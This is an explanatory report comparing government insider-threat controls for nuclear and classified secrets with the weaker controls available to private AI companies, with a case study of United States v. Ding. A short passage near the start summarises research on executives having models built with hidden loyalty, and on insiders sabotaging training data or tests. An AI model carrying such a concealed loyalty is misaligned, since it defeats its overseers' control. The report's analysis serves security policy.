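# Insider controls at private AI companies: what is lost without state authority and under competitive pressure

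## What state custody of dangerous technology rests on, and what an AI company has instead

Insider controls are the measures an organisation takes against misuse by people it has already let in. They include vetting (checks on a person's background, ties and conduct, before and during access), limits on who can reach what, approval by more than one person, monitoring, investigation and punishment. Governments built the most elaborate versions to guard nuclear weapons and intelligence secrets. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar problem. They guard their models with employment contracts and internal policies while racing one another to release new ones.

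In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith said that during the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of America's most sensitive technology sat inside government laboratories, military facilities and a fairly closed defence industry. He said a very large share of it now belongs to companies whose employees travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors. Feith wants the state to protect the technology there too. How much of that protection a company could provide on its own depends on what the protection consists of.

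### What an insider could do

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, secrets or premises who could misuse it. The US government's definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes both a spy and an engineer who is tricked into handing over a password.

Theft is the most familiar danger. A trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief could also retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour, and that the developer would no longer control how anyone used the copy.

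Sabotage is harder to spot. An employee who can edit training data, training code or the tests that a model must pass could change what the model learns. Companies use each model to help build its successor, so the damage could spread to later models before anyone noticed. There is little public evidence of such sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme on tampered models, cites a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run by altering code, but adds that little is known about the incident.

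An insider can also use the model without stealing it. Companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and answer requests that the public product refuses. Contractors can be insiders too. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The account is second-hand, but contractor access is an ordinary route for a breach.

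The insider with the most power may be the chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that a company's leaders could have models built with a hidden loyalty to themselves. That scenario assumes AI far more advanced than what existed when the paper came out. The paper recommends security that is effective even against a company's own senior executives, advice that also applies to less extreme kinds of misuse.

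Companies differ in how much of this they try to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Even a company that does commit may not defend against every kind of insider. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cited by Delaney and colleagues, placed sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, outside the security standard the company was then applying. Anthropic wrote that defending against them needed investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

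### The five supports of state custody

State custody is how a government guards weapons or secrets. In the United States, it rests on security clearances, military discipline, special rules for nuclear duty, investigators who can obtain warrants, and laws that define what is secret and what is an offence.

The clearest of the statutes is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, it is the only US statute that sets up a programme to restrict information; the classification of other military and diplomatic secrets rests on presidential orders. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly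 plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. A weapon design is Restricted Data from the moment somebody works it out, even if no official has stamped it.

The penalties depend on state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way faces up to ten years. The Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* also allows a life sentence for acquiring the data with the same intent. Its *Tampering with Restricted Data* allows one for altering or destroying the data with that intent, if the material is part of certain kinds of atomic work, such as federally funded research. Tampering is the state's nearest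 parallel to sabotaging a model. The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense" more broadly. It carries up to ten years for giving such information to someone not entitled to it, and life imprisonment or, in some cases, death for delivering it to a foreign government.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. Some four million Americans hold one, according to Steve Kelly's estimate in *Control & Computer Security* (2025), an interview about what AI developers might learn from government practice. Kelly, who spent two decades at the FBI, said investigators go back as far as an applicant's eighteenth year, knock on doors and talk to neighbours. The file may cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment, past jobs, social media and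 sometimes a polygraph test, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Lying on the forms can itself be a crime. After approval, the government enrols the holder in continuous vetting, which monitors criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new warning signs, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Even with a clearance, holders see only what their own work requires.

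The government has wide discretion over security clearances, and the leading authority for it is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine refit base in Bremerton, Washington, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance, citing old convictions and his failure to disclose some of them. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals against dismissal. An appeals court presumed that the Board could examine the reasons for the denial, and not only whether the Navy had followed its own procedures, because no statute ruled it out. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in the Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). It added that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an official may grant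 one only when that is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a passage the Tenth Circuit quoted the same year in *Hill v. Department of Air Force*. Under this standard, unlike in a criminal trial, doubt counts against the individual.

*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that officials have read far too much into the case. On its account, the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, and the Court's remarks on presidential power went beyond that question. If that is right, Congress could open clearance decisions to fuller review whenever it chose. For now, an agency can withdraw access on a suspicion it could never prove in court, and judges will not ordinarily review the merits of its decision.

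Members of the armed forces are also subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a criminal code that Congress enacted for them in 1950. Article 92 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or regulation, so breaking a rule on storing or copying secrets can be a crime even without proof that a foreign power gained from it. Commanders can impose minor punishments without a trial. Desertion and absence without leave are also offences, so members cannot lawfully walk out. In 2013 a court-martial sentenced Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst who had passed hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, to 35 years in prison (President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017). Civilian officials and contractors, who hold many security clearances, are mostly outside this code and answer to ordinary criminal law.

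Nuclear weapons are also subject to the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise when the other does something wrong or forbidden. The Personnel Reliability Program governs who may serve as one of the two. A clearance tests loyalty and discretion, and the Program adds a continuing check on whether the person is fit for the job. A certifying official first reviews the candidate's personnel file and medical record and interviews the candidate. Afterwards, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that might affect the person's judgement, such as a new prescription, heavy drinking or trouble at home, and the official can take the person off nuclear duty at once.

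Investigators with compulsory powers back up all of these. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to search a home or, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for an order to monitor a suspected foreign agent. Grand juries can subpoena banks and telephone companies. These powers have limits. Kelly thought it would be highly unusual to tempt a randomly chosen employee with an offer for secrets, because a sting needs reasonable suspicion beforehand. Agencies also run insider-threat programmes, small teams that search records for anomalies on the assumption that somebody hostile is already inside. Kelly advised keeping such a team a little apart from the security office, as a company separates its auditors from the people they audit.

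### The record of state custody

All five supports have failed at some point. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, when its secrecy was strictest. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, began selling secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1979 and continued, with interruptions, until his arrest in 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph test in those 25 years. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance as a contractor for the National Security Agency when he copied a large number of its documents in 2013. He left the country before prosecutors charged him and has lived in Russia since, beyond the reach of the penalties described above.

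The case of Jack Teixeira is in some ways the most discouraging, because his superiors saw the warning signs and still failed to stop him. Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had noticed him taking an improper interest in intelligence reports and had told him to stop, but left his access in place. In 2024, a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

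Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira had all passed vetting. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from the handling of human insiders, reports that most known insiders turn after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Even thorough vetting before hiring therefore looks for an intention that in most cases has not yet formed. The paper adds that much of personnel security has only a limited basis in evidence. When the interviewer asked whether the US government is good at this, Kelly said that nobody knows, because nobody has a way to measure it. A few notorious traitors among four million clearance holders might mean that the system works well or that it catches only some of the traitors.

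State custody has failed before, so it is an imperfect benchmark for AI companies. But the state has the advantage that it can apply the lessons of a failure across all its agencies. After Manning's disclosures, the government began requiring every agency that handles classified information to have an insider-threat programme that met a common standard, including small agencies that had never had one. After Snowden's, the National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators.

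### What a company has instead

A company can imitate each of the five supports. The table sets the nearest private equivalent beside each.

| Support of state custody | How it works | Nearest thing a company has | What the company's version cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes: Atomic Energy Act, Espionage Act | Define the secret for everyone; prison terms up to life | Confidentiality terms in an employment contract | Bind people who never signed, or imprison anyone |
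| Security clearance | Deep investigation, continuous vetting, doubt counts against the applicant | Commercial background check | Search government files for ties to foreign intelligence |
| Military discipline | Disobeying a security rule is a crime; leaving without permission is another | Dismissal | Hold a person who resigns |
| Two-person rule and Personnel Reliability Program | No one acts alone; constant checks on fitness for duty | Approval by a second employee before sensitive access or changes | Outlast a decision by management to drop it |
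| Investigators with warrants | Search homes, monitor communications, subpoena banks | Internal investigation of the company's own devices and logs | Compel evidence from outside the company |

Some of these substitutes are better than they look. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies count how many people can reach the weights, log every use of an internal model and require several people to approve sensitive operations, none of which needs a statute. A company can also read its own systems' logs without a warrant, within the limits of employment law, and it has far fewer trusted people than the government's four million. Second approval is probably the part of the state model that transfers best to companies, but the requirement that the second person understand the task is harder to meet. A reviewer who approves a long change to training code may have no realistic chance of spotting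 subtle sabotage in it.

A company's background check reveals less than government vetting. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, and cannot reveal contacts with a foreign intelligence service or exposure to blackmail. An employer can search public sources further, but governments hold the most important records. Some private employers, such as civilian nuclear plants, have access to those records by law.

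Three differences remain however well a company copies the state's other controls. The most basic is that a company has no power to compel or punish. Its heaviest sanction is dismissal, which also ends most of its hold over the person. A fired engineer still knows how the model works and may join a rival within a month, whereas someone who loses a security clearance loses access to classified work generally. The company can sue for breach of contract or give its evidence to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges for stealing trade secrets. Either way, the power to compel or punish lies with a court, so the company's threats to an employee depend partly on what the state will do.

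An executive who finds a company's security policy inconvenient can also rewrite it, grant an exception or replace the person who enforces it, unless a board, a contract or a law prevents this. State custody has this problem too. Presidents rewrite the classification rules by executive order, and a president can order a nuclear strike alone, although the two-person rule binds the officers who would carry it out. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for the physicist Robert Oppenheimer over the objections of Army security officers, saying that Oppenheimer was essential to the work. But Congress makes some of the rules that constrain the head of a government agency, such as the Espionage Act, which neither Groves nor any president could repeal. Courts and inspectors general outside the chain of command can enforce these rules. At an AI company,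 the same person may write a rule, want to break it and judge the breach.

The last difference is that security slows a company down, and its competitors do not have to wait. Race pressure is the disadvantage a company expects from any measure that slows it but not its rivals. Kelly recalled going to a secure office every day of the Covid pandemic, with no phone allowed inside and no option to work from home. The government treats that as a cost of doing business, and taxpayers pay for it. At private firms, Kelly saw the pressures of the business model as a real barrier to protecting technology. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list what the strongest protection of research ideas would involve: isolated and shielded workrooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They add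 that some of this might be impossible without government help. A company that imposed all of it alone would probably lose researchers to one that did not.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, grades the security of AI systems from level 1 to level 5. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab using only its own money could reach level 3, which should stop moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4, against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three. Level 5, against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. Some of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI labs, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Their explanation for why labs would need state help is still a standard economic one: each further layer of protection costs more than the last,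 while most of the benefit goes to the public. Mitch and colleagues also doubt that self-regulation will be adequate under competitive pressure, though they warn that strict government requirements could shut out small firms and slow innovation.

Competition also gives companies some reason to pay for insider controls. A company whose weights are stolen loses something it spent heavily to make, and one whose model is sabotaged may have to train it again. The commercial case is weakest for controls that stop employees from using an unreleased model against people outside the company, because those people suffer most of the harm while the company pays the full cost of the controls.

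## Private nuclear plants and weapons contractors: vetting backed by the state

Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, and they investigate and watch their staff far more closely than ordinary employers do. Private firms also run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories and do much of its classified defence work. Businesses can therefore maintain strict insider controls, but in all of these cases federal rules require the controls and give the company powers it would otherwise lack.

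### One worker's path into a nuclear plant

A maintenance technician who works alone at a commercial nuclear plant needs "unescorted access" to the fenced protected area, and perhaps to the vital areas that hold the equipment most important to safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, sets the conditions in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from off site.

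The company cannot start its checks until the technician signs a consent form. The technician may withdraw consent later, but that ends the application, and other plants can see the withdrawal. Once it has consent, the company verifies the technician's identity, reads a full credit history and talks to referees from outside the family. It also reviews three years of employment, and must check with every employer from the most recent year and the main employer in each month of the two years before that. By comparison, the questionnaire for a security clearance covers the last ten years of employment.

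The technician also gives fingerprints, which go through the NRC to the FBI. A reviewing official at the company evaluates the entire criminal record the FBI returns and decides on access. A conviction does not automatically rule the technician out, but the official has to judge what it implies about the technician's reliability. The official may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal.

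The next step is a standardised psychological test for signs of disturbed personality or mental illness. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance, and anyone whose scores cross them must have a clinical interview. Reactor operators, armed guards and plant network administrators have an interview whatever their scores.

The technician must also pass a drug and alcohol test under separate fitness-for-duty rules, known as Part 26. Testing continues after hiring. Each year, the number of unannounced random tests must equal at least half the number of workers covered by the rules, and the plant also tests people whose behaviour arouses suspicion. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive result and for at least five years after a second. A worker who tries to cheat a test loses access permanently.

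Before starting work, the technician takes a course in behavioural observation and passes an exam on it. Everyone with access must report colleagues whose conduct might endanger the plant, and must also report their own arrests. The reviewing official can refuse access as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but can grant it only after evaluating all the required information, including the results of the psychological test, however urgently a manager needs the technician.

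The checks continue for as long as the technician has access. A supervisor reviews the technician every year, and the company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in the most sensitive jobs. Every 31 days, a manager must also approve the list of people allowed into each vital area, keeping only those who still need to go there.

If the official refuses access, the company must explain why, let the technician supply more information and provide an impartial internal review. The technician stays out during the review. Other nuclear plants can see the refusal and are not allowed to let the technician in, even under escort, unless they repeat the full initial process. An AI company that dismisses an engineer has no comparable way to keep that person away from a rival's models.

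### Weapons laboratories and defence contractors

The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories but hires contractors to run them. A Honeywell subsidiary, for example, has operated Sandia National Laboratories since 2017. Staff must join the department's Human Reliability Program if they handle nuclear explosives or the largest quantities of weapons-usable material, or if they know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, managers should first look for tighter physical or administrative controls that would make it unnecessary to put a job in the programme.

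An entrant needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest, and must then pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. All four recur every year. Workers take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months and must appear within two hours of being notified. They also have a psychological interview every year and a written test every third year. They must immediately report any condition that needs medication or treatment. Some also take a polygraph test.

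At a nuclear weapons contractor, a supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must remove that person from sensitive duties at once. The removal alone does not justify cutting the person's pay. A federal manager, not the contractor, decides whether to revoke the person's certification, and any doubt counts against the worker. At a commercial power plant, the company makes the decision under federal rules.

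Cleared defence contractors, the firms that the government allows to handle classified information, follow a third set of rules, 32 CFR Part 117. Under these rules, the government investigates each worker. The firm must appoint a senior official to run an insider-threat programme, train its cleared staff and monitor activity on its classified computer systems. The official combines information that might otherwise stay in separate departments, such as a disciplinary complaint in personnel files and unusual downloads in computer logs. The firm must report damaging information about a cleared employee to the government, which can then suspend the clearance. The firm must also inspect its own programme each year and certify to the government that it has done so.

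### What the state lends

State authority is the power to compel, investigate and punish that only a government holds or can lend. All three kinds of firm use some of it, in different forms.

| What the state lends | Commercial nuclear plants | Weapons laboratories | Cleared defence contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | FBI criminal history | Full clearance investigation | Full clearance investigation |
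| Legal cover for intrusive measures | Drug, alcohol and psychological tests | The same, plus medical examinations and some polygraphs | Monitoring of classified systems; reports on employees |
| A rule that binds competitors | Every licensed power reactor | Every contractor with staff in designated jobs | Every firm that wants classified work |
| Inspection | NRC | Energy Department | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
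| Penalties on the firm | Fines, orders, loss of licence | Fines, loss of contract | Loss of the clearance that the firm needs for classified work |

Employment law restricts medical and psychological testing by ordinary employers, but a nuclear plant's operator can defend such testing by pointing to a federal regulation that requires it. But government-ordered drug tests count as searches under the Fourth Amendment, so workers can challenge them on constitutional grounds, which they could not do if a private employer had acted alone. Union members at the Diablo Canyon plant in California brought such a challenge, but in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's random testing.

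The same vetting rule binds every plant, so none can gain a competitive edge by dropping the psychological test to hire faster. The NRC can also raise the standard for all plants at once. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered them to tighten security, and the Federal Register (2009) lists more thorough background investigations of employees among the results.

Penalties on the firm give its managers a reason to care about an employee's lapse. In 2006 police searching a home in Los Alamos found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken from the weapons laboratory. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The Energy Department also proposed a $3 million fine against the University of California, which had run the laboratory until a few months before. The NRC can fine power companies too. It also approves each plant's security plan, and a company needs its permission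 for any change that would make the plan less effective. Executives at a power company therefore cannot weaken a vetting policy on their own, as executives at an AI company often can.

### Cost, fairness and effectiveness

The NRC now considers some of these controls wasteful, and in June 2026 it proposed loosening many of them. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that this would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly $1 million per plant. Vetting accounts for only part of the savings, since the estimate also covers armed guards, drills and spent-fuel storage. A large AI company could easily afford this. Delay would probably be a bigger problem, because new recruits couldn't work on sensitive systems until every check was complete.

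One change would end the repeated credit checks, which plants have run under the current rule since 2009. The NRC says experience has shown that these checks add little, and that criminal records and colleagues' observations are better at revealing trouble. The proposal would also lengthen the gaps between audits and drop the annual review of workers whose supervisors see them often. Other changes might strengthen the system. Plants could use saliva tests, which staff can watch from start to finish, for all drug testing. They could also carry out some checks less often if they joined a government service, such as the FBI's Rap Back, that notifies them when a worker is arrested.

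The test results support both sides of the argument. Plants must send their results to the NRC every year, and *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) uses them to put the number of failures in 2025 at 1,174, the most in five years. Plants also caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. Most people caught cheating have submitted something else, such as synthetic urine, as their own sample. The rise in failures could mean more drug use, more hiring or better detection, and nobody knows how many people cheat without being caught.

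Moltzen also describes a reactor operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which belongs to a federally owned utility but follows the same rules. The operator gave a sample in a random test in July 2025 and went back on duty two days later. The laboratory reported a positive result for cocaine nine days after that. The test caught someone no supervisor had reported, but only after he had worked at the controls.

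Drug tests reveal little about loyalty, and the other checks can also miss a worker's politics. Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley, an American, in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. He had passed background checks and worked as a labourer at several US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. There is no sign that he harmed any of the plants. His case suggests that such checks offer limited protection against a committed extremist, and a trained spy would presumably be even harder to detect.

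A rule also works only if the firm is willing to follow it. In August 2013 The Experts, a small defence subcontractor, learned that its employee Aaron Alexis appeared to be delusional. The company withdrew his access to classified work for two days, then restored it. It did not report its concerns to the government, although contractors were already required to. The next month Alexis used his valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he shot and killed twelve people. The government made insider-threat programmes compulsory for cleared contractors in 2016.

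The Human Reliability Program gives workers the most grounds to complain of unfairness. Supervisors must report signs of unreliability that include "moodiness, depression" and merely appearing to be under unusual stress. Someone who fears removal has a reason to avoid seeing a doctor, which would defeat the purpose of the medical checks. Workers at power plants have more protection. In *Exelon Generation v. Local 15* (2012), a federal appeals court held that NRC rules did not stop a union from challenging a denial of access before an outside arbitrator. Federal employees who lose a clearance ordinarily have no such review of the merits, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan*.

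Controls that rest on law can also weaken under commercial pressure. The NRC's proposal carries out a 2025 executive order to speed up reactor licensing, and Moltzen notes that much of the demand for new nuclear power comes from data centres. In announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) said that its rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The proposal would halve the rate of random testing for most of the plants' own employees but keep it unchanged for contractors, reactor operators and guards. The NRC justifies the difference with some 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. New York State objected that the agency had not properly analysed the cut's effects. The changes were apparently still pending in late October, when the agency finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, on a different subject (gHale,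 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). The NRC at least had to publish its reasons and invite objections before it could loosen the rules, and any change will apply to every plant.

### Why a frontier AI company is in a different position

A power company needs a licence to run a reactor, and a defence contractor needs a clearance for the firm itself to do classified work. The government can therefore require both to vet their staff as a condition of doing business. A frontier AI company needs neither a licence nor a clearance to train a model or sell it to the public, so if it stopped vetting its staff, no federal agency could close it down by withdrawing a licence.

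Some AI companies take classified work, and the contractor rules then apply to them. But those rules protect the government's secrets and the systems that hold them. They do not cover a commercial model's weights just because the same company made the model. An engineer who does not work on the classified contract could have full access to the weights without a clearance.

The threat to take away a contract is also more credible when the government can easily replace the firm. After the Navy Yard shooting, Hewlett-Packard dropped The Experts, the company it had hired for the Navy work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a much larger contractor, kept its intelligence business after Edward Snowden copied the National Security Agency's files while employed by the firm. A government that came to rely on one or two AI companies might find it just as hard to punish them.

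The state could lend AI companies some of its powers without requiring them to hold a licence. The law already lets banks and schools check the FBI criminal records of people they want to hire. Congress could give AI companies similar access, and a company might welcome it, since the checks would cost little and slow hiring only slightly. A company would have less reason to volunteer for random testing or outside inspection if its rivals did not have to accept them.

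Mitch and colleagues compare two ways of bringing AI companies under such rules. Congress could require every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards, backed by inspections, fines and the power to suspend operations. They think this would provide the most security but place the heaviest burden on industry. Alternatively, the government could buy AI only from developers that met its standards. That would cover only companies that wanted federal business, and developers could decide to do without it if the standards were too strict. An AI company with enough private customers can make that choice, which is hardly open to a firm that depends on classified contracts.

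## United States v. Ding: criminal law applied to an AI company's insider

Federal trade secret law protects an AI company even if it has no licence or government contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Anyone who steals one can go to prison, and the maximum sentence is longer if the thief intends to help a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets and of doing so to benefit China. By September the judge had thrown out half the convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison.

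### What Ding took and how Google found out

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved 1,255 documents this way, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of them held trade secrets. These documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

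Ding was meanwhile building a second career, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan ($14,000) a month. He left that job in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, took a 7 per cent stake. That November he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on Google's scale.

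Google's security staff nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, after noticing 66 files going from his work computer to his personal account. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China. Ding denied having or wanting another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case. Lying to a company investigator is not in itself a crime, but lying to an FBI agent about the same thing would have been.

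About three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off Ding's access within an hour and referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google had collected his work laptop and phone, but it could not search his house, open his personal devices or stop him from boarding the plane. On the morning of 6 January, FBI agents with a warrant broke down his door and took his passport.

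Google was already monitoring its staff with software that recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, but pasting text into a notes app removed the labels that one tool used to recognise confidential documents. Ding had also left his badge with an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding's laptop was connecting from China, and nobody compared the two records. According to trial testimony, Google noticed a small part of the theft and learned of the rest only because of the tip, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting it.

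### The charges and the verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A new indictment in February 2025 sorted the documents into seven categories and charged two crimes for each category. Both crimes come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and prosecutors must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) |
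|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, uploading, altering or destroying the secret without authorisation, among other acts | The same |
| Information | A trade secret | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Who benefits | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent tied to it; the defendant must intend or know this | Anyone but the owner, economically; the defendant must intend this |
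| Harm to the owner | Not required | The defendant must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner |
| Maximum per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Outcome for Ding | Jury convicted on seven counts; judge acquitted | Jury convicted on seven counts; convictions stand |

At trial, the defence focused on whether the documents were trade secrets at all. In the opening statements, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, argued that Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents and that one document marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. She told the jurors that being a bad employee was not a crime and accused prosecutors and Google of turning workplace rules into criminal laws.

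The jury deliberated for less than three hours and on 29 January 2026 convicted Ding on all 14 counts. These were the first convictions for economic espionage involving AI, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Krsulich's argument failed, but it could succeed in a case involving a company with weaker security. Information is not a trade secret unless the company took reasonable measures to protect it, and an employee who copies unprotected information has not broken either law. Nuclear secrets classed as Restricted Data, by contrast, stay protected even if someone stores them carelessly.

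### Why the espionage convictions failed

Economic espionage requires a person to intend or know, at the time of the theft, that it will benefit a foreign state. The prosecution's best evidence of a link to the Chinese state dated from the autumn of 2023, months after Ding had finished uploading the files in April. He met the Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and officials at a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. Around December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

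At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have conceived the plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government.

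Ding did copy the files once after the meetings with state bodies, when he downloaded them from his personal account to his own laptop in December 2023. Prosecutors might have solved the timing problem by telling the jury that this download was itself a theft. Chhabria found that they had not done so at trial, and Ding's lawyer said a few sentences would have been enough.

The theft convictions survived because theft requires a different intention. In an order of 29 June, Chhabria wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026)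 that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

The espionage law can still reach someone who deals only with a company, because it covers any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains. Walter Liew, a California engineer, supplied Chinese state-owned companies with DuPont's stolen method for making a white pigment, under contracts worth about $28 million. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2014. Liew had a state customer during the thefts. An employee who steals first and looks for a buyer later is harder to convict of espionage, unless prosecutors can point to a later crime, such as giving the files to a foreign government.

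### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. The prison term may have been kept under a year for immigration reasons. A theft sentence of a year or more generally makes the crime an "aggravated felony", which leaves a permanent resident such as Ding almost no defence against deportation.

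The government then acted against Ding's backers without going to court. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. For a MiraclePlus fund on the list, the sanctions freeze any property within US reach and forbid nearly all dealings except importing goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). The department had to conclude that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets, but it did not have to convince a jury or prove that anyone had meant to help the Chinese state.

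China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to US sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The same report says the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals. If the department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. Ding is appealing against his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

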